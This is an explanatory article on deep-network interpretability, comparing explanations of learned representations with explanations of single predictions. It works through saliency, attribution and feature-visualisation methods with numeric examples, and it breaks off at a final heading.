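# How to find out what a deep network has learned: explaining representations rather than single predictions

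## What does a deep network learn, and where is it held?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. Programmers write only the outline of those calculations. Training sets the numbers in them by automatically running the network on many examples and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. This produces a working program without a description of how it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their research survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

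A network's representations are the ways its internal quantities encode information about inputs, and they show what the network has learned. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) compares studying representations to explaining the data structures inside a program, as opposed to tracing one run of the program from input to output.

### Units, weights and activations

A network consists of units, and the units form layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function *f*:

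activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

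The standard way to set the weights is back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described for small networks. A forward pass computes the activations layer by layer. The procedure then compares the output with the desired output and works backwards from the last layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats.

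One of their networks is small enough to understand completely. It had six input units, each set to 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit, which was meant to come on when the six digits read the same forwards and backwards. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs, hidden unit A had weights of about 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Hidden unit B had nearly the same weights with the signs reversed. In each unit, mirrored positions have opposite weights, so equal digits in those positions cancel. For the input 100001, A's sum is 14.2 − 14.2 = 0. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so both stay off, and the output unit, whose bias is positive, comes on. An asymmetrical input always leaves a remainder, because the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4 and no two different halves can balance. The remainder switches on either A or B, which switches the output off.

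Nobody designed this solution. A training example specifies what the output unit should do, but the right states for the hidden units are, in the paper's words, "not specified by the task". The same paper describes a second network that shows this more clearly. Rumelhart and his co-authors drew up two family trees of identical shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians, and trained the network to complete facts such as "Colin has-aunt …". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. Yet among the six hidden units that received the person's name, one came to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The researchers trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it completed the remaining four correctly.

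They found those roles by looking at the weights of six units. Modern networks have far too many weights for that, but after training, someone still has to discover what the hidden units encode.

### One image through a classifier

People use convolutional networks mostly for images. For teaching purposes, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) trained a very small one in *CNN Explainer* to sort pictures into ten classes, including lifeboat, ladybug, pizza and espresso. A photograph of a cup of coffee, for example, enters this network as a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

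A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results, so the sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the kernel. One sweep produces a map of activations, with one number for each position. The layer has several sets of kernels, and each set produces its own map, called a channel. A channel is one unit applied at every position. If the unit responds to curved edges, its map shows where they are.

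The picture of the coffee cup passes through four such layers, each followed by a ReLU. Two pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest number in each small block. After the last pooling, ten channels of 13 by 13 positions remain, or 1,690 numbers. Ten output units, one per class, each take a weighted sum of all 1,690, and a final step (softmax) converts the ten sums into scores that add up to one. If the network classifies the picture correctly, "espresso" has the highest score. On pictures held back from training, the network's top class was right 70.8% of the time.

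Practical classifiers are much larger. ResNet, the example that Gilpin and colleagues used, has about 50 million weights and carries out some ten billion operations for a single image. Studying its representations is feasible because it has only about 100 layers, with between 64 and 2,048 channels at each position, so there are far fewer places to look than there are operations. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the units of another image classifier, InceptionV1. They reported units for edges and curves in the early layers and for floppy ears and wheels in later ones, and traced in the weights how a unit for cars draws on units for wheels and windows. *Zoom In* acknowledged that other researchers doubted whether such units represent what they seem to represent.

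### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. To continue the text "The tourists walked across the Golden Gate Bridge", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. At this point the numbers for "Bridge" are the same as they would be for any other bridge.

From here on every token has a running list of numbers, its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it. At any depth, therefore, the stream is a plain sum,

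stream after layer L = token's initial numbers + everything that layers 1 to L have added.

The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) add information to the streams. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. In the example, a head can bring information about "Golden" and "Gate" into the stream of "Bridge"; in models of this kind, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP then processes each token's stream separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that once attention has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one stream, an MLP can combine them into a representation of the landmark itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every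 token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what comes next.

The MLP contains an ordinary layer of hidden units, called MLP neurons. Each applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of the stream, and a second set of weights turns the resulting activations into an addition to the stream. There are typically four times as many MLP neurons as entries in the stream. The longer name is worth keeping because, as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out, "neuron" alone can refer to a single entry in any of a transformer's activations, and an entry of the residual stream is rather different from an MLP neuron.

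### Single units, directions and whole layers

Gilpin and colleagues sorted the research on representations by how much of a layer it takes in at once.

The smallest object is a single unit, such as one channel in the coffee-cup classifier or one MLP neuron. A researcher can collect the inputs that activate the unit, look for what they share, and name the unit accordingly. This works well when the unit responds to one thing, but some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

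A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If three units have activations of 2, 0 and 1, then the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions matter because a network can spread a property over many units instead of encoding it in one. In the residual stream, there is little alternative to studying directions, because the individual entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights around it to match without changing the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues explain that individual MLP neurons do have some special status, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. A layer contains infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs some principle for choosing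 among them.

One can also ask what information a layer's activations contain as a whole. Gilpin and colleagues cite a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Other researchers fed the activations of one of its internal layers to a simple classifier, which could tell bird species apart. The layer evidently held a good deal of information about birds that the network's own task did not require. This result does not show which units or directions hold that information.

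### Two basic operations

Most of the methods for studying any of these objects rest on one of two operations, or on both.

The input gradient of a unit is a list with one number for each part of the input, stating how fast the unit's activation would change if that part changed slightly. The calculation is the same backward pass that training uses, except that the weights stay fixed and the derivative is with respect to the input. Following the gradient uphill, step by step, produces an input that activates the unit more and more strongly. For a unit in the output layer, the gradient shows which pixels the score for a class is most sensitive to. (Words do not change by small amounts, so with text researchers take the gradient with respect to the numbers that stand for each token.)

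A gradient describes only small changes around one input, so it can mislead about larger ones. In the symmetry network, when unit A is near its threshold, its gradient is proportional to its weights, and the outermost digits count about four times as much as their neighbours. But the input 100000 turns A fully on, and its activation curve is flat there. The gradient is therefore close to zero for every digit, even though changing the first digit to 0 would switch A off.

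Ablation means removing a unit or a direction and seeing what changes. The researcher sets the unit to zero, or to its average value, runs the network again, and compares the outputs. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the layer's activations that lies along it. In the symmetry network, 56 of the 64 inputs are asymmetrical, and A alone switches the output off for half of them. With A fixed at zero, the network would classify those 28 as symmetrical and the other 36 correctly. Ablation shows what the rest of the network uses A for, whereas the gradient of A shows what drives the unit. In large networks the results are harder to interpret, partly because setting a unit to zero can put a layer into a state that no real input would produce.

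### Why ask what a model has learned

Developers already test networks on examples held back from training, and for many purposes that is enough. But such a test can easily miss a shortcut, which is a cue that accompanies the right answer in both the training and test data. Suppose every lifeboat photograph in the small classifier's data happened to show open water. A network that detected only water could do well on the lifeboats in the test and then fail on one in a museum. Anyone who suspected this could test the network on photographs of lifeboats on land, but for shortcuts that nobody suspects, it would help to have a list of what the network responds to. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, noted that networks can inherit hard-to-notice biases from their training data and that their performance often drops unexpectedly in some situations.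 They also cited images that look like noise to a person but that networks had labelled as particular objects with 99.99% confidence.

Language models accept such a wide range of inputs that testing covers very little of it. Elhage and colleagues noted that people keep discovering capabilities in a large model, some of them harmful, even years after its training. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these systems are "grown more than they are built", so their makers can neither predict unwanted behaviour with confidence nor rule it out. Barez and colleagues add that a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability, but failing to find the capability does not establish that the model lacks it. Examining the model's internals might work better, although they caution that accounts of those internals are often incomplete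 as well.

A network may also have learned something people do not know. Zhang and colleagues argued that when a network outperforms older models of some scientific data, it must have found knowledge those models lacked. Amodei gives the example of DNA and protein sequences, where AI has improved prediction but the patterns behind the predictions are often hard for people to understand. *Zoom In* describes a more modest case. Olah and colleagues kept finding puzzling units in InceptionV1, which turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other. That contrast is a good sign of an object's edge when the background is out of focus, but the researchers had not thought of it as a visual feature until they found it in the network.

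## How does explaining a representation differ from explaining a prediction?

A representation explanation describes what a network, or part of it, has learned, and does not depend on any one input, while a single-prediction explanation describes why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. For a network that recognises lifeboats, a representation explanation might describe which colours, shapes and surroundings raise the network's score for that class, whereas a single-prediction explanation would identify what in one photograph led to the label "lifeboat".

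*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses almost the same calculation to explain a representation and a prediction in the same network. The network learned from 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. It gives class c a score S_c(I) for image I, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

To show what the network had learned about a class, they searched for the image that maximises

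S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily extreme values count against an image. Starting from a blank image, they followed the input gradient uphill to an artificial picture that combined several aspects of the class's appearance. Later authors call such an input a prototype, and many of them replace the simple penalty with others that give more natural-looking pictures. Simonyan and his co-authors maximised the raw score because a search can also raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes.

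To explain the score for a given photograph I₀, they computed the gradient of S_c at I₀. At each pixel they took the gradient's largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and they displayed the results as a saliency map. The maps were good enough to locate objects. In a 2013 competition, boxes drawn from them had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained on images without marked object positions.

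The search for a prototype and the saliency map use the same gradient. The search uses it only to update the image at each step, and keeps the final image. A saliency map shows the gradient at one photograph. That is why, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, only the saliency map is specific to an image.

### A worked example

A score with two inputs is enough to show what each approach leaves out. Say that x₁ measures how much orange paint a picture shows, x₂ measures how much water, and the score for "lifeboat" is

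S = 3·max(0, x₁) + 4·max(0, x₂ − 1).

This network has two ReLU hidden units, one for paint and one for water. The water unit outputs zero until x₂ exceeds 1.

A photograph of a lifeboat in a museum might have the values (1, 0), which give a score of 3. The gradient there is (3, 0), so water looks irrelevant. That is correct for this picture, which has no water and whose score wouldn't change if a little were added. But the same boat at sea, at (1, 3), would score 11, mostly because of the water. From the gradient at (1, 0), we can't tell whether the network counts water as evidence for a lifeboat, ignores it, or counts it as evidence against one.

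To find the prototype, we set λ = 0.5. Paint contributes 3x₁ − 0.5x₁², which is highest at x₁ = 3. Water above the threshold contributes 4(x₂ − 1) − 0.5x₂², which reaches its maximum of 4 at x₂ = 4, whereas leaving water out contributes 0. The best prototype is therefore (3, 4). It contains more water than paint, so anyone who saw it would suspect that the network relies on the sea.

However, gradient ascent may not find it. Starting from (1, 0), the gradient for water is zero at every step, so x₁ climbs to 3 and the search stops at (3, 0). That point is a local peak with a value of 4.5, while (3, 4) has a value of 8.5. The search also misses the water from any start with x₂ below 1, including a blank image. If λ is greater than 1, the penalty on water exceeds its contribution to the score at every level, so even the best prototype contains none.

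Finding (3, 4) would still leave much unknown about the network. A network that computed the plain sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ would have the same best prototype, even though it would respond to the slightest trace of water. The prototype also doesn't explain why the museum photograph scored 3. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about inputs close to the boundary between two decisions, where users most want to know which features counted for and against, and a prototype helps little.

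### Moving the prototype towards one input

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, considered whether one can move gradually from the general question to the particular one. A class can have several typical appearances, so a single prototype may represent it badly, and a user may care about only one region of the inputs, such as patients at one stage of a disease. Subtracting a further penalty, η‖x − x₀‖², keeps the prototype near a reference input x₀, and a larger η keeps it closer.

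With the museum photograph as x₀ and λ still at 0.5, the best prototype changes as follows.

| η | Paint (x₁) | Water (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| just below 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| just above 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0 |

Water shrinks from 4 to 2 and then drops abruptly to 0, because beyond η = 0.5 the two penalties together outweigh anything it could add to the score. After that the prototype approaches (1, 0), the photograph the user already had. Montavon and colleagues concluded that it is pointless here to ask for a good prototype, and better to ask which features of the given input make it representative of the class.

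Even when η is large, the prototype still carries some information, because its small difference from x₀ is approximately the gradient at x₀ of the rest of the objective, divided by 2η. Multiplied by 2η, the difference in this example is (2, 0). The paint component is 3 from the score minus 1 from the λ penalty, and the water component is zero. So a prototype search that can hardly leave the input gives, after this rescaling, a saliency map with a small correction for the λ penalty. The search can no longer take the large step over the threshold that revealed the water.

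### Ways to explain a single prediction

The gradient is also limited as an explanation because, as Montavon and his co-authors note, it shows what would make an image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car. Several later methods try instead to divide the score among the parts of the input. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not always do this. For the boat at sea, at (1, 3), the gradient is (3, 4), so the products are 3 for paint and 12 for water. They add up to 15, but the score is 11.

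Integrated gradients avoid this mismatch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the input with a baseline, often a black image, and take the gradient at many points along the straight line between the two:

score of feature i = (input value − baseline value) × average gradient for i along the line.

The water unit is off for the first third of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the average gradient for water is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, and water's score is 3 × 8/3 = 8. Paint's score is 3. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

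Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides what it receives among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Here the 11 points split into 3 for the paint unit and 8 for the water unit. If the bias takes no share, the inputs then receive the same amounts. On one large image classifier, Samek and colleagues produced 204 explanations per second with LRP, compared with 5.8 with integrated gradients.

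LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches, grey out random selections of them, and record the model's output for each altered version. They then fit a weighted sum of a few patches to these outputs, giving the versions closest to the original the most influence. For text, they remove words instead. In one test, a classifier that told atheist from Christian newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy was using words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. The choice of parts limits what LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro".

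SHAP scores each input feature using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe revealing the features to the model one at a time. A feature's score, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this one has three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. The number of feature combinations doubles with each extra feature, so practical versions use a sample of them.

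Attribution methods can credit inputs differently even when the credits add up to the same total. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the 1, since raising the 3 would not change it. Shapley values split the output equally, since it stays at zero until both numbers are present. The paper calls a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

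With a blank picture as the comparison, all of these methods give water a score of zero for the museum photograph. LIME never varies something that is absent, and Lundberg and Lee require a score of zero for missing features. Better saliency methods therefore don't recover what the gradient left out, but a different comparison can. If the comparison is a typical picture at sea, (1, 3), integrated gradients give the museum photograph 0 for paint and −8 for water, meaning that the missing water lowered its score by eight points. But the user would have to think of that comparison, and someone who already suspected that water mattered would hardly need the method.

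*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a much more general result. For models as flexible as neural networks, any method that is complete and linear (meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores), as integrated gradients and SHAP are, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves. The paper recommends choosing a concrete question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, that would mean raising x₂ to 3 and seeing the model's score go from 3 to 11.

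### Competing definitions

Several authors have tried to define the difference between these two kinds of explanation. Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as the translation of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a form people can make sense of, such as an image. They define an explanation as the set of input features that contributed to the decision in a given example. Gilpin and colleagues compare representations to a program's data structures and contrast them with "processing", or why a particular input leads to a particular output. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) lists learned representations and individual predictions, and adds two more targets: the model's overall behaviour, which researchers can study by grouping many saliency maps, and the training examples that best represent what the model learned.

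These researchers would all separate a saliency map from a prototype, but they disagree about what a prototype explains. Montavon, Samek and Müller wrote in 2017 that they wanted to characterise a model's behaviour without explaining its internal representations, and prototypes were among their main tools. Two years later, Samek and Müller listed prototypes as a way of explaining learned representations. Gilpin and her co-authors also classed Simonyan's synthetic images, a kind of prototype, as explaining representations, specifically the role of individual units. Both views are reasonable. A class score is the activation of an output unit, and the search that produces its prototype also works on any hidden unit, but a prototype for the output shows nothing about how the network computes that output.

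In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) distinguish between *where* a network looks and *what* it is looking for. Saliency maps address the first question, and their own method addresses the second by matching hidden units to visual concepts. Saliency maps leave the second question open because pixels, unlike the inputs in the worked example, have no names. A map that highlights the hull of a boat does not show whether the network responded to its colour, shape or texture. Samek and Müller add that a map does not show whether two highlighted regions matter separately or only together.

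*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses the same words the other way round, taking its questions from the vision scientist David Marr. In its scheme, saliency maps help to answer *what* a system does and *why*, while finding units that detect particular features (its example is from earlier work by Bau's group) helps to answer *how* the system works and *where*. The two uses are compatible because Bau's "where" means a place in the image and Marr's means a place in the machine.

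Papers still differ on what the broader terms "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) uses "explainability" for methods that score input features and "interpretability" for the study of neurons, layers and parameters. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the model. Readers therefore have to check what a method does rather than rely on its label.

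### Global explanations and hidden units

A more common division is between local explanations, which cover one case, and global ones, which cover a model's behaviour across many. Global explanations are not the same as explanations of representations.

Rule extraction shows why. It aims to replace a network with if-then rules that give nearly the same outputs. The pedagogical approach, as *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) calls it, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Suppose the small network labels a picture "lifeboat" when the score reaches 6. A rough rule would give that label if paint is at least 2 or water is at least 2.5, though it would miss some pictures with moderate amounts of both. The rule is global, and it exposes the reliance on water better than the gradient did. But it contains no information about hidden units, and would be the same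 for a network that had two hundred of them and gave the same outputs.

Other methods, called decompositional, derive rules from individual hidden units. But Gilpin and colleagues describe one such method that later rewrites the rules in terms of the inputs, so the final rules contain no hidden units. They classify rule extraction as an explanation of processing, although it is not about any particular input.

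Surveys that sort methods only by scope obscure the difference between explaining a representation and explaining a prediction. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists both TCAV, which tests directions in a hidden layer, and simple models that approximate a whole network as global methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on AI that reads tissue samples, classifies methods by whether the explanation is part of the model or comes afterwards, whether the method depends on the type of model, and whether it is local or global. None of these criteria covers what the explanation is about. LRP, for instance, works through every hidden layer, but its result is a score for each pixel.

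Sundararajan and his co-authors argue that if two networks give the same output for every input, a saliency method should explain their predictions identically, however differently the networks are built. They criticise LRP because it can break this rule. The rule makes sense for explaining how the output depends on the input, but it would be a mistake to apply it to explanations of hidden units, because two such networks can have entirely different hidden units. One way to test what kind of explanation a method gives is therefore to ask whether the explanation could change if someone replaced the inside of the network without changing its outputs.

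Combining this test with the local/global division gives four cases:

| | Depends only on inputs and outputs | Describes hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| **One input** | gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP | how much each hidden unit contributed to this output |
| **Inputs in general** | class prototypes, pedagogical rules | what a hidden unit responds to |

Explanations of a single prediction can also score parts of the network, as in the top right cell, though people often associate them with highlighted pixels. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) survey methods that score neurons, attention heads or whole layers by their contribution to one output. They find that these methods use the same techniques as those that score pixels: altering something and watching the output, taking gradients,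 or fitting a weighted sum. Ablating the water unit lowers the score from 11 to 3 for the boat at sea, so the unit contributed 8, but changes nothing for the boat in the museum. A researcher can't tell from these results that the unit responds to water without looking at what activates it across many inputs.

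## What input does a hidden unit respond to most?

A researcher can find out what a hidden unit responds to by searching a dataset for the inputs that activate it most, or by synthesising a new input, using gradient ascent to increase the unit's activation. Both are forms of feature visualisation, although many papers use that name only for synthesis, also called activation maximisation. In a well-known 2012 study, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and one of its hidden units learned to respond strongly to cats' faces. The researchers used both search and synthesis to visualise what the units had learned.

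### Searching a dataset

Researchers run the network on every image in the dataset, record the unit's activation for each one, and look at the images with the highest values. For a channel, they commonly rank images by the channel's average activation over all positions. If whole photographs contain too much to show what the unit responds to, researchers can cut the photographs into patches and rank those.

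The results are real photographs, and they often show what the unit responds to in several settings. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points out that a dataset also lets a researcher look across the whole range of activations. But a photograph contains many things at once. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) notes that dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so it can be hard to tell from the top photographs which of the two activates the unit.

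### Synthesising an input

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced synthesis in 2009. The researcher first decides what to maximise:

| To picture | Maximise |
|---|---|
| a channel at one position | its activation there |
| a whole channel | its average activation over all positions |
| a direction | the similarity between the layer's activations and the direction |
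| a whole layer | the sum of its squared activations (the "DeepDream" objective) |
| a class | the class score before softmax |

The search usually starts from an image of random noise, which is more likely than a blank image to switch some ReLU units on. It then repeats three steps:

1. Run the network forwards and compute the chosen quantity.
2. Run it backwards to find the input gradient of that quantity.
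3. Add a small multiple of this gradient to the image.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated this 2,560 times for each image. The same procedure can maximise two units together. When they added a unit for mosaics to one for black and white, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

They expected synthesized images to be much better than photographs at separating the things that activate a unit from the things that merely appear alongside them, because the search adds whatever raises the activation.

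### Why the plain method produces noise

In practice, the plain procedure fills the image with high-frequency patterns, in which the brightness alternates every few pixels. They look meaningless to people but activate the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* links them to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. Such patterns rarely occur in photographs, so training does little to stop a network from responding to them.

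The causes are not fully clear, but the network's architecture seems to play a large part. A max-pooling layer passes the gradient back only to the largest number in each block. Convolutions that skip positions also treat pixels unequally. If a kernel three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. The gradient therefore has a checkerboard pattern, which builds up in the image over many steps.

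One remedy is to penalise high frequencies. A total variation penalty lowers the image's score when neighbouring pixels differ. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect, because it acts as a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods also weaken real edges, which are high-frequency patterns. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem a little.

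Another method is to transform the image at random before each step. Fine noise that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, so only patterns that survive small changes can build up. Olah and his co-authors shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

They also had the search adjust the strengths of waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The broad waves are much stronger in natural images, so the search works on a scale where every frequency has equal energy. A step of a given size then changes the broad waves more than the fine ones. Working in this Fourier space does not move the peaks of the objective, but it can change how fast the search climbs and which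 peak it reaches. The pictures developed faster and looked much better, though the three researchers could not tell whether the search was only reaching the same peaks sooner or was also finding different ones.

### Priors learned from real images

A stronger remedy is to use a second model that has learned what real images look like. Montavon and colleagues describe two versions. The first adds the log-probability that this model, which they call an expert, gives to the image:

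log p(class | image) + log p(image)

By Bayes' rule this equals log p(image | class) plus a constant, so the search looks for the most probable image of the class, to the extent that both models are accurate. The second version uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels.

They tried both the expert and the generator on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, along with a simple penalty that kept the image close to the average example of its class. The network classified every resulting prototype with full certainty, but only those made with the expert or the generator were sharp and realistic, so the realism evidently came from the added model.

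Montavon and his co-authors warn against too strong a prior. If the image model used as the prior fits its own data too closely, the search in effect maximises the prior itself, and the picture can hide the network's faults. Suppose a network recognised lifeboats by the water alone. An image model trained only on photographs of lifeboats at sea would put a boat in the picture anyway, and the user would see nothing wrong. For finding faults, they think a weak prior that favours natural colours can be enough. A stronger one makes more sense when the network is known to be right about a class and the aim is to learn what the class looks like.

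### Several pictures of one unit

A synthesised picture usually shows just one thing that activates a unit. To get more variety, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesised several images at once and added a diversity term, which lowers the objective when the images resemble each other. They measured resemblance by comparing which channels of a layer were active together in each image, a technique from research on artistic style.

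In one case, a single picture showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The top photographs broadly supported this description and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The diverse pictures for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, so that unit was clearly polysemantic. But the diversity term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, or divide a unit's inputs in unnatural ways.

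### Vision transformers and text

Researchers refined these techniques on one convolutional network, InceptionV1, and the techniques worked poorly on many later networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens. The resulting images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, no matter how many random transformations were used.

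MACO cannot produce an image with an unnatural balance of frequencies. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases, which people mainly use to recognise objects. It needs just two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

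Fel and his co-authors synthesised images for 500 classes from a vision transformer called FlexiViT and gave them to six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned between 64% and 96% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 25% to 61% of the images from the 2017 method. The MACO images therefore contain patterns that other networks also associate with the class, but they may not show everything FlexiViT uses. When the researchers removed the cropping and noise, the class score more than doubled but the images looked less natural, so the most natural-looking images are not the ones that activate the network most.

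Researchers also use a different technique for vision transformers, developed by Amin Ghiasi and colleagues. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes a useful control, which applies the same procedure to a transformer with random weights. If an untrained network produced equally structured pictures, the structure would come from the procedure rather than from anything the network had learned.

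Text poses a more basic difficulty, because words do not change by small amounts. A search that adjusts the numbers that represent each token soon arrives at numbers that match no token, and the nearest real word may not activate the unit at all. Some researchers have synthesised text anyway, and language-model agents can now write text to activate a neuron, but researchers still usually search a dataset.

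### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The older approach is still used, often on directions or learned features instead of single units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the 2017 method to directions that represent concepts, because the plain search still gave high-frequency artefacts. *SALVE* (2025) and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) visualise features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned features. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends synthesis to features inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

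Other recent methods change the objective. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference images instead of maximising the unit's activation. It collects reference images, such as the patches that activate a unit most, and records the activations of earlier channels on them. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations, sorted from lowest to highest, match those of the references. An image that repeats the same dog's nose many times fails to match because it produces too many high values. For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by its LRP relevance to the unit, to keep the grass that often appears behind birds out of the image for a beak unit. The results look much clearer on vision transformers, but they depend on the reference images and can miss whatever those leave out.

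Diffusion models also provide strong priors. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for prompt words that make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produce images that activate a unit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that prompts restrict such methods to what words can describe. At each step of their method, EnergyDPS, the generator removes noise as usual and also moves the image in the direction that raises the unit's activation.

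Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 sparse features from the image model DINOv3. Four people and two language models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were not told which method had produced which images. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for an earlier prompt-based method. The clearer images are a real improvement, but the raters did not have to predict what the features would respond to, and none of the sets consisted of real photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model, much as Montavon and his co-authors had warned.

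### Can people predict a unit from its pictures?

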